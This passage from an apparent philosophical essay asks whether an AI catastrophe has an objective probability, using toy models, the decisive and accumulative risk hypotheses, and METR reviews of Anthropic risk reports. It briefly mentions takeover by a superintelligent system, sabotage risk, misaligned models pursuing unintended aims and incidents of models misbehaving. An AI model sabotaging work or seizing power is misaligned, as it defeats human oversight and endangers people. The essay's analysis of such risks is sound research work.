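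Individual decisions are a better candidate. In Sterelny's account, armies and monarchies make history more contingent because one person's decision can redirect everyone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, sees a similar concentration of power in the AI industry, where owners' decisions can shape how later systems behave. He compares these decisions to the choice of a width for railway tracks. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible widths, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard.

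Whether a decision by the head of an AI company has an objective probability depends on how choice works. On one view, a free choice is open until the person makes it, and the options have no probabilities until then. But a decision also depends on who spoke last, how tired the person is and what a rival announced that morning. If many small accidents tip the balance, the decision may resemble a spin of the roulette wheel, with a probability that hardly depends on the probabilities we assign to the accidents. This seems plausible for a close call, and less so for a decision that reflects settled convictions.

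A decision can also matter less than it seems, because someone else might make the same one. Suppose ten companies could each take the same dangerous step, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 0.89. If one company's decision has no probability, the chance still lies between 0.87 and 1.

Unlike asteroids, people can respond to a forecast. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Warnings about AI may instead make the predicted catastrophe less likely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

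If governments act only on a published risk of 15 per cent or more, and acting cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 5, no published forecast can be correct. A figure below 15 leaves the risk at 30, while a figure of 15 or more lowers it to 5. The catastrophe still has a definite probability once the forecast is published, and someone who does not publish their own estimate could know it. If governments instead responded gradually, with each published percentage point lowering the risk by half a point from 30, a forecast of 20 per cent would be correct.

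Longo's view that living systems create new possibilities would be the most serious threat to a stable objective probability if it also applied to technology, because some routes to a catastrophe would not yet belong to any set of histories. Jedlička's call to consider a wider range of futures does not raise this problem, because he means possibilities that current scenarios leave out. The reply to Longo about intelligence also applies to catastrophe, because we already have the concept of human extinction, whatever inventions might lead to it.

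### Many routes to the same end

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as mass manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment, weaken societies until a modest shock causes a collapse they cannot recover from. She leaves probabilities for separate study.

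Under the accumulative hypothesis, the final trigger matters fairly little, as in the view that another spark would have started a European war if the archduke had lived. A simple model suggests that each of the smaller harms also matters less. Suppose there are 20 possible disruptions, each with an independent chance of 0.5, and that society collapses if at least 12 occur. The chance of collapse is 0.25. It rises to 0.32 if one particular disruption is certain to occur, and falls to 0.18 if that disruption cannot occur. If that disruption had no probability, the limits on the chance of collapse would therefore be 0.18 and 0.32, a narrower range than the 0.02 to 0.30 for event A.

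The result is much less secure if something affects all the disruptions at once.

| Chance of each disruption | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |

Jedlička's main criticism of Kasirzadeh is that she considers only feedback that makes the harms worse and overlooks the resistance they would provoke. He expects conflict over AI and cites the Luddites, who broke machines in English textile districts in 1811 and 1812, and the strikes by Hollywood writers over AI. Strong resistance might reduce all the disruptions together, but violent resistance might make some of them worse. If nothing determines how people will respond, an outcome that can be reached by many routes may lack an objective probability, just as one that depends on a single decision may.

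Bensinger and colleagues, most of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, more or less regardless of who builds it. But they also think governments can prevent the catastrophe by acting forcefully. On this view, extinction is robust across histories in which such a system is built, but it causally depends on whether one is built at all. If, for illustration, the chance of extinction were 0.95 with the system and 0.01 without it, the overall chance could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how likely people are to build it.

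A few writers ask whether AI was inevitable. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) argues that some ingredients of intelligence, such as error correction, arise in many natural systems, but that the path to digital AI on Earth depended on details ranging from carbon chemistry to the economics of computing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns against assuming that the present state of AI was inevitable and ties it to current commercial and political circumstances. Neither point settles the chance of a catastrophe from now on, because that chance depends on a starting state that already contains advanced AI.

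### Low for now

Some recent judgements of AI risk apply to particular models at a particular time. Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its models, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has reviewed several. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the company's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic extended the claim to later models only within a stated scope.

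A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its newer models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

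In the earlier example, event A could be the arrival of models capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The review bears on the chance of a catastrophe before A. It gives little reassurance about the chance after A, because the main reason for thinking the risk low, the models' limited ability, would be gone. Similarly, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found that the risk from AI that speeds up AI research was low for the July models, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

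The chance of catastrophe could also change quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with size. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce systems able to overpower states.

Part of this uncertainty may not involve chance at all. Whether a certain training method would produce a dangerous model when scaled up may already be settled, like the result of a coin toss hidden under someone's hand. Suppose the company is certain to try the method at the next scale. The objective chance of a catastrophe is then already 0.30 if the method becomes dangerous at that scale and 0.02 if it does not. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely may reasonably believe in a catastrophe to degree 0.16, but that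 is not the objective chance. Testing the method on a smaller scale might help to show which chance is correct.

### Chances, beliefs and decisions

People who believe in a true probability can explain what such tests are for. On their view, forecasters who say 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent disagree about that probability, and better evidence about the models would bring at least one of them closer to it. These believers can also explain how a chance can exist without anyone having measured it. But determinism leaves only chances of 0 and 1 at the level of particles, so they have to defend chances at a higher level, as List and Pivato do. They then have to say which description fixes the chance when different descriptions of the same moment give different numbers.

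Those who think that all probabilities are degrees of belief do not face this problem. They can give A a probability whenever they have an opinion about it, so they always get a total. But two people who say 0.02 and 0.30 may both be coherent, and neither can be wrong about the true chance, because on this view there isn't one. They can still criticise each other for ignoring evidence. However, the tournament suggests that sharing evidence does not always bring people together, since Narayanan and Kapoor quote its organisers as reporting that few participants changed their minds.

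*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes a position between these two. On this view, a probability is what a model predicts for a case described in a certain way. The paper accepts that one event can therefore have several probabilities, depending on which class of cases we put it in. It also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who concluded that conditional probabilities are basic because any probability depends on how we conceive of the event. This fits the example of event A, where the conditional probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 can hold even when nothing fixes the total probability.

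Governments may be able to act on conditional probabilities alone. Suppose a law would cut the chance of a catastrophe after A from 0.30 to 0.10 and change nothing else. The range for the total probability of catastrophe would then narrow from 0.02–0.30 to 0.02–0.10, even if A has no objective probability. A government that tolerates a risk of up to 0.10 could not tell whether the risk was acceptable without the law, but would know that it was acceptable with it.
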